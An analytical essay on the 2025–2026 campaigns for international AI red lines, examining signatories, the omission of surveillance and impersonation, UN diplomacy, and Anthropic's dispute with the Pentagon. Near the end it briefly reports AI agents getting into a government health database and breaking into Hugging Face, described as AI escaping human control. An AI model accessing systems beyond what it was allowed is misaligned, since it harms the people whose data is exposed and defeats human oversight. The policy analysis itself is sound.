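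This criticism applies more to some philosophers than to the two appeals, neither of which relies on the number of people who might live in the distant future. Someone who thinks AI has a substantial chance of causing a disaster in the next twenty years can worry for the sake of people already alive. AlgorithmWatch also accepts that AI poses long-term risks and wants "robust guardrails" for an uncertain future, so its disagreement with the campaigners is partly about whose methods and funding should set the agenda.

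Müller and Spielkamp even offer an argument that would have justified a mixed list. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, making it harder for countries to cooperate and leaving them unable to deal with existential threats. They think this path to collapse is about as plausible as one that begins with an AI pursuing the wrong goals, though they acknowledge that their point about neglected risks needs research. If they are right, people campaigning against extinction have their own reason to oppose mass surveillance. The organisers of both appeals missed this argument and listed the rights harms beside the catastrophes without connecting them.

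Who else signed may also have mattered. OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief information security officer and more than two dozen Google employees signed the Global Call, as did Open Philanthropy's programme director for AI governance and FLI's president. Müller and Spielkamp complain that AI companies can use research on long-term safety to look responsible while avoiding accountability for present harms. In another appeal, *No AI for Atrocity Crimes; No Safe Space for Complicit Tech Companies*, AI scholars and human rights advocates asked the UN to stop legitimising an industry that they accused of enabling grave violations of international law. They wrote that companies involved in such crimes "cannot be trusted" to address the crises they help create. People who hold that view might hesitate to sign alongside company staff, even if the appeal demands that the companies be regulated.

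The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024) drew on advice from civil society, academics and international organisations for a report on AI red lines a year before the Global Call, but it too is missing from the signatories. In a response to a UN resolution on AI, it urged states to ban emotion recognition and software that claims to detect a person's gender, which it regards as incompatible with human rights by design. A group that already wants specific bans gains little from an appeal that leaves open what to ban, and might worry that governments would drop its demands in favour of easier ones.

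The appeal reached some civil society groups that didn't sign. The international alliance CIVICUS interviewed Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, which helps non-profits use AI. Wang described engineered pandemics, mass surveillance and self-improving systems as parts of a single problem, and saw civil society as "at the forefront" of demands for regulation. Neither organisation is on the list of signatories, so groups that sympathised with the mixed examples didn't necessarily sign.

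### The Statement's named supporters and Ekō's petition

Robinson is the only person with a major human rights post among the 25 whom Hardin named. The other two borderline cases are Prince Harry and Meghan, described in the release as "digital safety advocates". Their campaigning against online harm to children is only part of their public work. Beatrice Fihn, another signatory, led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the Nobel Peace Prize. Nuclear disarmament is a humanitarian cause, but it isn't rights advocacy under the rule. Disarmament campaigners are also among the people most likely to sign a letter about catastrophe, whatever else it mentions.

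Ekō's petition is better evidence that the Statement reached beyond the AI safety camp. Ekō, formerly SumOfUs, mobilises its members against abuses by large corporations. The petition's 5,000 signatures make up 7 per cent of the total the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives on the Statement's site, or less than 4 per cent if FLI's higher total is right.

The figure of 5,000 is suspiciously round. Ekō may have stopped at a target, or the Future of Life Institute (FLI) may have copied the figure once and never updated it. Someone who shared the FLI letter on the Effective Altruism Forum on launch day guessed that Ekō's version had lighter checks and asked for less personal information. If so, its signatures are weaker evidence of who signed, although a privacy campaigner might well prefer a form that asks for less.

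Ekō's petition shows that a group with no history in AI safety was willing to ask its members to support a ban on superintelligence, but not that concern for civil liberties persuaded them. Some of the world's richest companies are pursuing superintelligence, which is enough to interest people who join campaigns against corporate power. Ekō isn't a rights group under the rule either, so its 5,000 supporters can't be counted as rights advocates.

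### The reasons signatories gave

Eight supporters explain their views on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and only Ressa mentions human rights. She warned of "epistemic chaos, engineered pandemics, and systematic human rights violation". Of the rights advocates who signed either appeal, she comes closest to giving the mixed list of risks as her reason. The first phrase is her own and reflects her long campaign against disinformation, while the other two are almost identical to the signed text. But Ressa launched the appeal, so she would naturally repeat it, and she didn't say she would have refused a text that mentioned only pandemics.

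Bruttin, Kidron, Sesan and Rotenberg gave no reasons on the site, but possible ones are easy to imagine. The signed text mentions the manipulation of children, which is close to Kidron's work, and disinformation, which matters to Bruttin. Rotenberg had promoted the Universal Guidelines, from which the organisers took their example of a ban on systems that can't be switched off. These links make the signatures unsurprising, but a reason for any of them would be just as easy to construct after the event.

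In their press release for the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the organisers sorted their best-known supporters into six groups, including Nobel laureates, policymakers and industry executives. They gave rights advocates no group of their own, and listed even Robinson among the former heads of state. They seem to have valued these advocates at least as much for their titles as for their work on rights.

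Of the eleven signatories of the Statement whom Hardin quoted, five mentioned control in some form. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, said that nobody should release a system as capable and lethal as humanity until its developers know it cannot escape. Mark Beall, who has also worked in national security, called superintelligence without safeguards "power without moral restraint".

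The signatories Zvi Mowshowitz quoted gave similar reasons. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said neither the United States nor China would win by building something much smarter than themselves that they couldn't control. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, thought it would be insane to develop superintelligence under competitive pressure with current understanding. Congressman Don Beyer wrote that people would miss the benefits of AI if they ignored the risks. None of these quotations mentions surveillance or civil liberties.

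FLI and Mowshowitz chose which comments to print, so the printed comments are a poor sample of opinion among the signatories. Someone who signed out of fear of state surveillance might never have sent a comment. But if the phrase about civil liberties had been an important reason for signing, at least one prominent supporter would probably have repeated it.

### Invitations, networks and earlier letters

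If the mixed lists were not the reason people signed, the simplest explanation is that someone they trusted asked them to. The Global Call's organisers invited prominent people and had 20 partner organisations to help find them. FLI has been collecting signatures since its open letters of the 2010s. Neither has published its invitations, so the evidence for this explanation is plentiful but indirect.

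Many signatories had signed similar texts before. Of the first 50 people on the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, 15 later signed the Global Call, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Audrey Tang. Seven of the 25 people in FLI's October 2025 release had also signed the Global Call. Most of these repeat signatories are scientists, so the overlap doesn't directly explain why rights advocates signed, but it shows that the organisers were recruiting people who already knew them and each other.

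Rotenberg belonged to that pool. He had signed FLI's 2023 pause letter, which left out surveillance and discrimination. The termination principle in the 2018 guidelines shows he was already willing to campaign on the loss of human control. He didn't need a list of rights harms to sign a letter organised by people in the AI safety camp. Hickok is his colleague, so it is hard to treat her signature as separate evidence.

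Ressa had supported the Vatican appeal earlier in September, alongside Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell. Kidron advises the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, where Tang is a fellow. Such connections are common among well-known people and may have played no part in Kidron's decision, but she probably didn't find the appeal by accident.

Robinson has the longest record of endorsing warnings about catastrophic AI. Before the Global Call appeared, she had chaired The Elders when they joined FLI in the February 2024 letter, and had signed a statement by the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

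Robinson signed both 2025 appeals, the Global Call and the Statement, though only the Statement mentions extinction. Her signatures show that the word did not put her off, at least when it appeared in a preamble she didn't have to endorse. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie feared it would put off most former heads of state.

Robinson's signatures can't show whether the rights language attracted her, because both texts contain some. The useful comparison would be with a text that doesn't mention rights, such as the 2023 extinction statement. She isn't among the first 50 names on it, but that means little unless somebody asked her to sign. Her comment for FLI is also inconclusive, because a threat to "our common humanity" could mean a loss of dignity, the end of the species, or both.

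Another signatory of the 2024 letter from The Elders and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Iranian lawyer and Nobel laureate Shirin Ebadi, is a better test of whether rights advocates need to see rights harms in a text before they sign it. She has spent much of her life defending political prisoners, women and children. FLI's summary of the letter lists the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI, but not surveillance or abuse by governments. So at least one eminent rights advocate was willing to sign a letter with FLI without a list of rights harms. However, Ebadi may have cared more about the other three threats than about AI.

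In 2017, however, Anthony Romero, the ACLU's executive director, signed FLI's Asilomar principles, which covered both liberty and self-replication. This is the best example of a mixed text winning over the leader of a major civil liberties group. But the principles appeared six years before the extinction statement, when the two camps had less reason to resent each other, and they were broad enough for almost anyone to accept. The ACLU's absence from the Global Call suggests that his signature didn't create a lasting alliance.

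Bruttin, Sesan, Ojo and the Latin American and Asian groups have no comparable record of signing earlier AI safety letters, so they are the signatories most likely to have been drawn in by the mixed list of risks. A group such as Paradigm Initiative, which campaigns on surveillance and internet shutdowns, would have had little reason to sign a sentence about extinction alone. But these signatories might also have signed because the appeal asked for an international agreement, or because a respected journalist was launching it. The organisers changed all of these things at once, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered.

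### Interviews and experiments on AI warnings

Two studies are relevant, though neither tested a mixed list directly. In 2023 Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached the first hundred signatories of the pause letter and interviewed a small group of those who replied. Relatively few interviewees saw AI as a looming threat to humanity. More were concerned about how fast companies were competing, and many didn't expect the six-month pause to happen or to achieve much.

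The pause letter listed social harms alongside loss of control, which makes it the closest thing to a mixed list that anyone has studied through interviews. The interviews support the idea that people with different worries can sign the same text, and that some will sign a demand they think governments and companies will ignore. But most of the early signatories were technologists and academics. They hadn't seen a version without the social harms, so nobody knows whether they would have signed that too. People who agree to be interviewed about a controversial letter may also want to distance themselves from its most dramatic claims.

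Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the complaint that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. In 2025 they published three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers.

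The catastrophic headlines made respondents more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they had read, respondents remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. If this holds outside a survey, an appeal can warn of both extinction and surveillance without either warning making readers care less about the other risk.

The result answers only part of the objection from the AI ethics camp. Müller and Spielkamp are worried about grants, political access and lawmakers' time. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research focused on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both alignment research and a lawsuit over facial recognition, even though a survey respondent can worry about many risks at once. Hoes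 and Gilardi measured opinions shortly after people read headlines, which isn't evidence about how institutions divide their money.

Their participants were also members of the public. A professional campaigner with ten years' work on surveillance won't change priorities because of a headline, and has other things to consider before signing, such as allies, funders and the wording of the demand.

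An organiser could test fairly easily whether a mixed list of reasons draws rights advocates to sign. They would write two versions of an appeal that differed only in whether the reasons included human rights violations, send each to a random half of several hundred rights advocates, and compare how many signed. Even a record of invitations and refusals from the 2025 campaigns would help, since eleven signatures would be a high response to 20 invitations but a low one to 500.

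## How surveillance and impersonation fared in the red-lines campaign after launch

After the launch, the organisers of the Global Call looked for specific prohibitions that governments might accept. By July 2026 they reported convergence on six areas of risk, which did not include mass surveillance or human impersonation. The FAQ still lists both as examples, so the organisers haven't renounced them, but governments are unlikely to start with either if negotiations ever begin.

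### The Security Council debate of September 2025

The UN Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025, two days after the launch. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Global Call, presented it to the Council. Secretary-General António Guterres gave governments four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent global rules, the integrity of information, and a narrower gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries (Mishra, 2025, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*). He also repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and wanted states to conclude a binding treaty on them "by next year".

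Part of Guterres's speech came close to the subject of impersonation. According to Ada Derana's *UN chief stresses need to ensure human control of AI* (2025), he wanted governments, platforms, the media and civil society to detect and deter deception by AI, including deepfakes aimed at peace processes and elections. The FAQ's example on impersonation doesn't mention deepfakes, and Guterres proposed tracing where content came from, which falls short of a prohibition.

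Neither report of the Secretary-General's 2025 speech to the Security Council mentions surveillance. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’* records that in December 2024 he told the same Council that AI in security systems raised concerns about human rights, "from autonomous border surveillance to predictive policing". He may have mentioned surveillance again in 2025 in a passage that reporters left out, but it wasn't one of his priorities.

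Segerie was delighted with the debate. He wrote that almost every member of the Council favoured regulation or red lines of some kind, and that diplomats had never discussed the principle so openly at such a high level. The two governments he quoted in support, China and France, were both discussing autonomous weapons. Although the United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI, Segerie was also encouraged by President Trump, who had told the General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI verification system to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. Three of the Council's five permanent members had therefore each named a type of weapon they were willing to restrict.

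### Six workshops and six domains

That autumn Segerie told his critics on LessWrong that he had run a workshop that day to prioritise concrete red lines. By July 2026 the organisers counted six workshops in five countries, all within six months. They held one in New York around the General Assembly, one in London at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, one in Singapore at a conference of AI researchers, one in Delhi during India's AI summit, and two in Paris, at UNESCO and at the university Sciences Po.

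Representatives of the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO took part, along with researchers from leading AI companies, civil society leaders and technical experts. The organisers don't mention anyone from the American or Chinese government. On the campaign's site, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, they write that the same six domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop:

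- CBRN uplift, which is help from AI in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

"Independently" is probably too strong, because the same campaign convened all six workshops and anyone who had read its FAQ beforehand would already have seen examples in four of these domains. The organisers do hedge the claim, calling the result "potential convergence". They are a little careless in the same answer, which covers events since the launch. They count Pope Francis among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, although he died five months before the launch.

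Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that participants at the Athens Roundtable workshop, where 76 experts from 16 countries met, judged red lines necessary in seven domains. Schwab and colleagues classify bans on surveillance under one of these domains, "human rights and justice".

| Subject | Campaign's FAQ, July 2026 | Athens Roundtable | The six common domains |
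|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Example since launch | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Two examples since launch | Named | Named |
| Offensive cyber | Example since launch | Named | Named |
| Autonomous weapons | Example since launch | Named | Named |
| Mass manipulation | Example added later | Named, with children's safety | Named |
| Children's safety | Example added later | Named, with manipulation | Named |
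| Mass surveillance | Example since launch | Under human rights and justice | Missing |
| Human impersonation | Example since launch | Not named | Missing |
| AI in nuclear command | Example since launch | Not named, but close to "military escalation" | Missing |

The experts in London asked for red lines on human rights, but the organisers reported only what all six workshops had in common. Even a subject raised at five of them would have been left out. The omission therefore looks less like a decision to drop surveillance, though it remains unclear why the other workshops didn't all raise it.

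The six domains cover all four of the FAQ's original behaviour lines but only one of its four use lines, autonomous weapons. The organisers later added two examples, on children and on superhuman persuasion, without removing surveillance or impersonation. These additions match the two domains that the FAQ had lacked, and the workshops probably prompted them.

A red line on surveillance had its best chance at UNESCO, whose member states had already accepted a sentence against surveillance in 2021. UNESCO's observatory on AI ethics has a subgroup on red lines within its network of civil society organisations and academics. The subgroup has spent months refining possible prohibitions through events and research on earlier proposals. In their July account, the organisers describe this work but don't name any red line that came out of it.

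### Delhi, Geneva and New York in 2026

The organisers had a timetable for 2026. States could endorse a first set of red lines at the Delhi summit in February, the UN's new scientific panel could write a brief on red lines that inspectors can verify, and a UN dialogue in Geneva in July could summarise an agreed list. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing ministers would start them.

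The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, as AP (2026) reported. One member is Maria Ressa, who launched the Global Call, and the call's organisers had hoped the panel would define red lines. Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the American mission, said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies open to influence from authoritarian regimes that want "controlled surveillance societies". She was using surveillance as an argument against giving the UN any power over AI. If American diplomats hold to that view, a UN treaty against mass surveillance would not win them over, even though they say they dislike the practice.

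In Delhi, Guterres said he wanted "less hype, less fear" and that the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026). UN India's *India AI Impact Summit* quotes his message that AI "must belong to everyone". The organisers list their Delhi workshop among the campaign's successes, but they don't list any endorsement of red lines by states there, which they would be unlikely to omit.

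The scientific panel warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users." UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* lists this warning just before the Geneva dialogue in its timeline. The term "malicious users" might include a government that misuses AI against its own citizens, but it isn't usually used that way.

At the Geneva dialogue on 6 and 7 July, Guterres asked for human rights to guide the development of AI and for common methods of evaluating risk. His firmest demands concerned weapons and children. Dawn's *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future* reports that he wanted international law to forbid autonomous weapons, and companies to pledge to prove that any system children can use is safe. He said that governments test every toy, yet AI had reached children before anyone asked how it would affect them. Both subjects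 are among the campaign's six domains. He also warned about the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, which is closer to what surveillance campaigners say, but he didn't call for a related ban.

In September, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, France chaired the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. France argued that the Council should deal with AI because the technology makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's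 representative called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety.

On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The incident could have supported an argument about privacy, but in New York it was treated as another example of AI systems escaping human control, like the agents that had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July.

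The UN General Assembly voted on another of the FAQ's uses, AI in the command of nuclear weapons. It backed a Mexican resolution warning about this use by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (OKDiario's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026)). Surveillance and impersonation have had no comparable vote. Like them, nuclear command isn't among the six domains, so a subject can win support at the UN without featuring in the campaign's workshops.

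The nearest thing to the general resolution that the organisers had planned was a Russian draft on AI governance. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved it on 25 November by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) gives 42. The United States and the European Union objected. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

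The draft excludes military uses and affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military ones. According to CNews, its sponsors want to widen access to the technology and prevent a few companies and states from monopolizing it. The draft also requires respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. North Korea and Belarus were among the sponsors, which suggests that a government can support that wording without giving up much. Neither report mentions a prohibition on any use of AI.

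### What twenty middle powers prohibit

Schwab and colleagues provide the only systematic evidence on whether the six domains resemble countries' existing laws. They examined twenty "middle powers", which they define as places that matter in AI markets or diplomacy but have no frontier developer. The sample ranges from Kenya and Peru to Japan and Britain, and includes the European Union as a separate jurisdiction.

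Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They applied the same eight-step test to every candidate and worked from primary texts, using AI to help extract provisions from much of the material. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The researchers collected 101 instruments, including statutes, guidance, strategies and unpassed bills, and also recorded searches that found nothing.

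Of the 127 prohibitions counted, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability regardless of how it is used, and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. Bans on use are almost four times as common as capability bans, which correspond roughly to the campaign's red lines on behaviour. About half of the bans on use are binding, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. This is unsurprising, because legislatures are used to telling people and companies what they may not do.

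Schwab and colleagues then found that the Athens list of domains covers 54 per cent of the prohibitions, while the campaign's six domains cover 43 per cent. They attribute most of the difference to human rights and justice, a domain missing from the campaign's list. That domain contains twelve prohibitions on surveillance, nine of which don't fit any of the campaign's six domains. Eight of those nine come from Article 5 of the EU's AI Act.

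The researchers call these provisions "the largest body of binding AI prohibition law in the sample", but note that they fall outside the six domains on a strict reading. The provisions all come from one article of one statute, and their number depends on how finely the researchers divided it. The researchers also excluded rules on defence and national security, where governments do much of their surveillance, and searched for general-purpose AI, whereas most facial recognition is a narrower technology. A survey of surveillance law would presumably find far more provisions.

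The paper reports even less on impersonation. Adding it as a separate domain would bring in only one provision, a non-binding guideline in the United Arab Emirates that requires notice when a system can convincingly pass as a human. The count omits the AI Act's much stronger duty to disclose, perhaps because the researchers didn't class it as a prohibition or had already placed it under manipulation. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many countries have rules on impersonation.

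Rules against impersonation may also be spreading without any ban. An expert on Chile told the researchers that chatbots on the country's commercial websites now identify themselves as AI after the national consumer agency recommended it, though businesses resisted at first. If a recommendation can achieve this, a treaty seems more elaborate than necessary.

Schwab and colleagues found hardly any law covering the catastrophic domains, with a single prohibition on CBRN uplift and none on offensive cyber capability. The workshops converged on several dangers that middle powers have barely legislated on, and left out one that the European Union partly bans, with heavy fines for violations. The lack of law could be a good reason to choose those dangers, since international agreement is most useful where national law is missing. But it weakens the organisers' claim that red lines are what states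 can most easily agree on.

Even the existing prohibitions are often hard to enforce. The drafters named no way to detect a breach in 56 per cent of them, and in a larger share of the absolute bans (27 of 39), which most resemble red lines. None of the 127 prohibitions sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Experts at one of the campaign's Paris workshops had said that enforceable red lines require agreed thresholds, the means to verify compliance and a diplomatic coalition.

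The study isn't independent of the campaign. Caio Machado, one of the five authors, works at The Future Society, which helps manage the Global Call. The authors also thank the Call's two lead organisers, Niki Iliadis and Segerie, for feedback and help verifying findings. These ties make their point about surveillance more credible, because people close to the campaign had little reason to exaggerate a gap in it, though they may have softened their criticism. They add that the campaign still names surveillance among its examples, so they treat it as missing from the six domains but not from the campaign's position.

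### Three explanations for the omission

The organisers don't explain in their FAQ why surveillance and impersonation are missing from the six domains, so any explanation is an inference. Three are worth testing: that governments protect their own surveillance, that the workshops lacked the right people to raise it, and that the organisers wanted to include only the most severe harms.

Government self-interest may partly explain why surveillance didn't make the list. Governments use AI to watch people, and officials from several attended the workshops. Even the AI Act's ban on live facial recognition by police has exceptions, and the Act doesn't apply to national security. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because states also build autonomous weapons and conduct cyberattacks, and both subjects made the list.

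A better, narrower explanation is that a treaty on domestic surveillance limits a government's own police and offers it very little in return. The organisers argue in their FAQ that rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would "transcend their borders". France would be safer if Russia gave up autonomous weapons, but would gain nothing so tangible if Russia stopped filming its own citizens. Human rights treaties also offer governments little in return, yet states have signed plenty of them, often without changing much. The explanation doesn't cover impersonation either, since few governments have an obvious interest in defending chatbots that pretend to be human.

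The choice of participants is a plausible explanation for how surveillance fared. The one workshop known to have asked for red lines on human rights was part of a conference on the rule of law, which is more likely to attract lawyers and rights campaigners than a meeting of AI researchers. The large rights organisations hadn't signed the Global Call, and organisers tend to invite people who already support them. But civil society leaders did attend the workshops, and two of the six took place at UNESCO and during a summit in Delhi that wasn't mainly about catastrophic risk. The question can't be settled from the campaign's account, because it doesn't break attendance down by workshop.

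The severity criterion has the most direct support. The organisers write that the primary purpose of red lines is to prevent "the most severe and potentially irreversible harms for humanity and global stability". This explains the absence of impersonation fairly well, since a customer briefly mistaking a chatbot for a person doesn't meet that standard, while an engineered pandemic does. Impersonation on a scale that could swing an election would be severe, but the workshops could have discussed that as mass manipulation.

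Severity is a much less convincing reason to leave out surveillance while keeping children's safety. The organisers describe the harm to children as "cumulative" and possibly "not immediately visible", which is also true of constant surveillance. Surveillance may also be harder to reverse, because a government that can identify everyone who organises a protest is hard to remove. Children's safety has a different advantage in that no government or company will openly oppose it, so Guterres could ask for a child safety pledge in Geneva without antagonising any member state.

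I think no single explanation covers both harms. Impersonation probably dropped out because it is either too minor or already part of manipulation. The organisers reported only what all six workshops had in common, which is probably why surveillance was left out, since people pressed for a red line on it at only some of them. Governments' interest in keeping their powers may have contributed, but the organisers' account does not show any official objecting to a line on surveillance.

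### Where the end-2026 deadline stands

The signatories had asked for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. The organisers' timetable was always more modest, since either of its final steps would only have started negotiations by then. By late November, with five weeks left, governments had taken neither step. The Russian draft dealt with access to technology and the UN's role, and no group of ministers had launched treaty negotiations.

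Autonomous weapons were the best test of whether states would accept a red line in even one of the six domains. Campaigners had worked on the issue for more than a decade, and most countries supported a treaty. In November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, without committing to binding limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations but failed. Activists blamed Russia and the United States. The talks are held under a convention with 128 parties and require consensus, so any party can block a deal.

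Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might fall short. Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". States missed Guterres's 2026 deadline, whether it was for concluding a treaty, as he wanted in September 2025, or for launching negotiations, as the Los Angeles Times describes it.

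This is discouraging for the approach behind the six domains. The organisers may have left out surveillance because other subjects would be easier to agree on, but those subjects haven't moved quickly either. A red line on surveillance would need agreement from many of the same governments, with fewer years of diplomacy behind it.

Guterres set a new deadline on 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* adds that he wanted independent and credible oversight. He may have asked for less than a finished framework, since dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as calling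 on states "to begin discussions", which they could do within a year without producing anything.

A risk-management framework also differs from a list of prohibitions. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) describes plans for comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, while letting countries follow their own approaches. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports his suggestion that states could start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. Those would suit CBRN uplift, which a laboratory can test for. A government could take part in all of them and still put facial recognition cameras on every street. The only prohibition Guterres reportedly asked for in Bridgetown was on autonomous weapons.

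His term ends with the year, so he won't be in office to pursue any of this. He said he would advise his successor to make the framework a priority, but as of late November the UN had not chosen a successor.

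## The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's surveillance limits, and later appeals

In 2026 a dispute over a limit on AI surveillance reached the American courts. The limit came from a company's contract and was unrelated to the red-lines campaign. Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department blacklisted the company. Several of the large rights groups missing from the Global Call then filed briefs in the case, though not all of them supported Anthropic.

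### What Anthropic refused

According to a later court petition by Anthropic, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. The company signed a $200 million contract in July. In September, the month of the Global Call's launch, the department insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

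Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to drop those too, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless by itself, but AI can combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". On this view, a promise to obey the law doesn't rule out mass surveillance, because the law allows much of it.

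Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He thought current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement, but he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help the department develop them. This limit is not a red line in the Global Call's sense, since it could lapse once the technology improved. The surveillance limit is closer to one, because he called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. But it protects only people in the United States, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, whereas UNESCO's statement against mass surveillance makes no exception for foreigners.

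The limit is also less precise than it sounds. A commentator for the legal site Lawfare objected that "mass surveillance" is not a term of art in American surveillance law and doesn't correspond to any legal category. Still, Amodei described something government agencies already do and named the customer that wanted the restriction removed.

The department wanted to decide for itself, within the law, how to use software it had bought. It didn't say that it wanted to spy on Americans. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained on CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The restrictions Michael described are much broader than the two limits Amodei described. Amodei had also written that the department was already using Claude for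 operational planning and cyber operations.

### The blacklisting and two conflicting rulings

Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and made the formal determination on 3 March. The label, which the government normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries, bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

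Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in late March. In August she ruled that the designation before her was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, welcomed the decision but noted that Lin had left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are protected speech. Her ruling therefore protects a company that criticises the government in public, but may not protect one that quietly refuses a contract term.

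The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority relied on Claude's refusal to help some government researchers with their questions and on Anthropic's objection that an operation under consideration would break its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the department feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the judges found this fear reasonable. They also held that a supplier can be a risk under this statute without meaning any harm, whereas Henderson would have required malicious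 intent.

The department's best argument is that a model might refuse a request in the middle of a battle, a concern that would apply to any supplier that kept a veto. But the department could have dealt with this by buying from another company, which Amodei accepted was its right. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made a deal within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, apparently on terms that Anthropic had rejected. The designation went further by restricting what other companies could use. Some of the evidence for it was also thin. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory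 send updates.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In late November the petition was still pending and the designation was in force.

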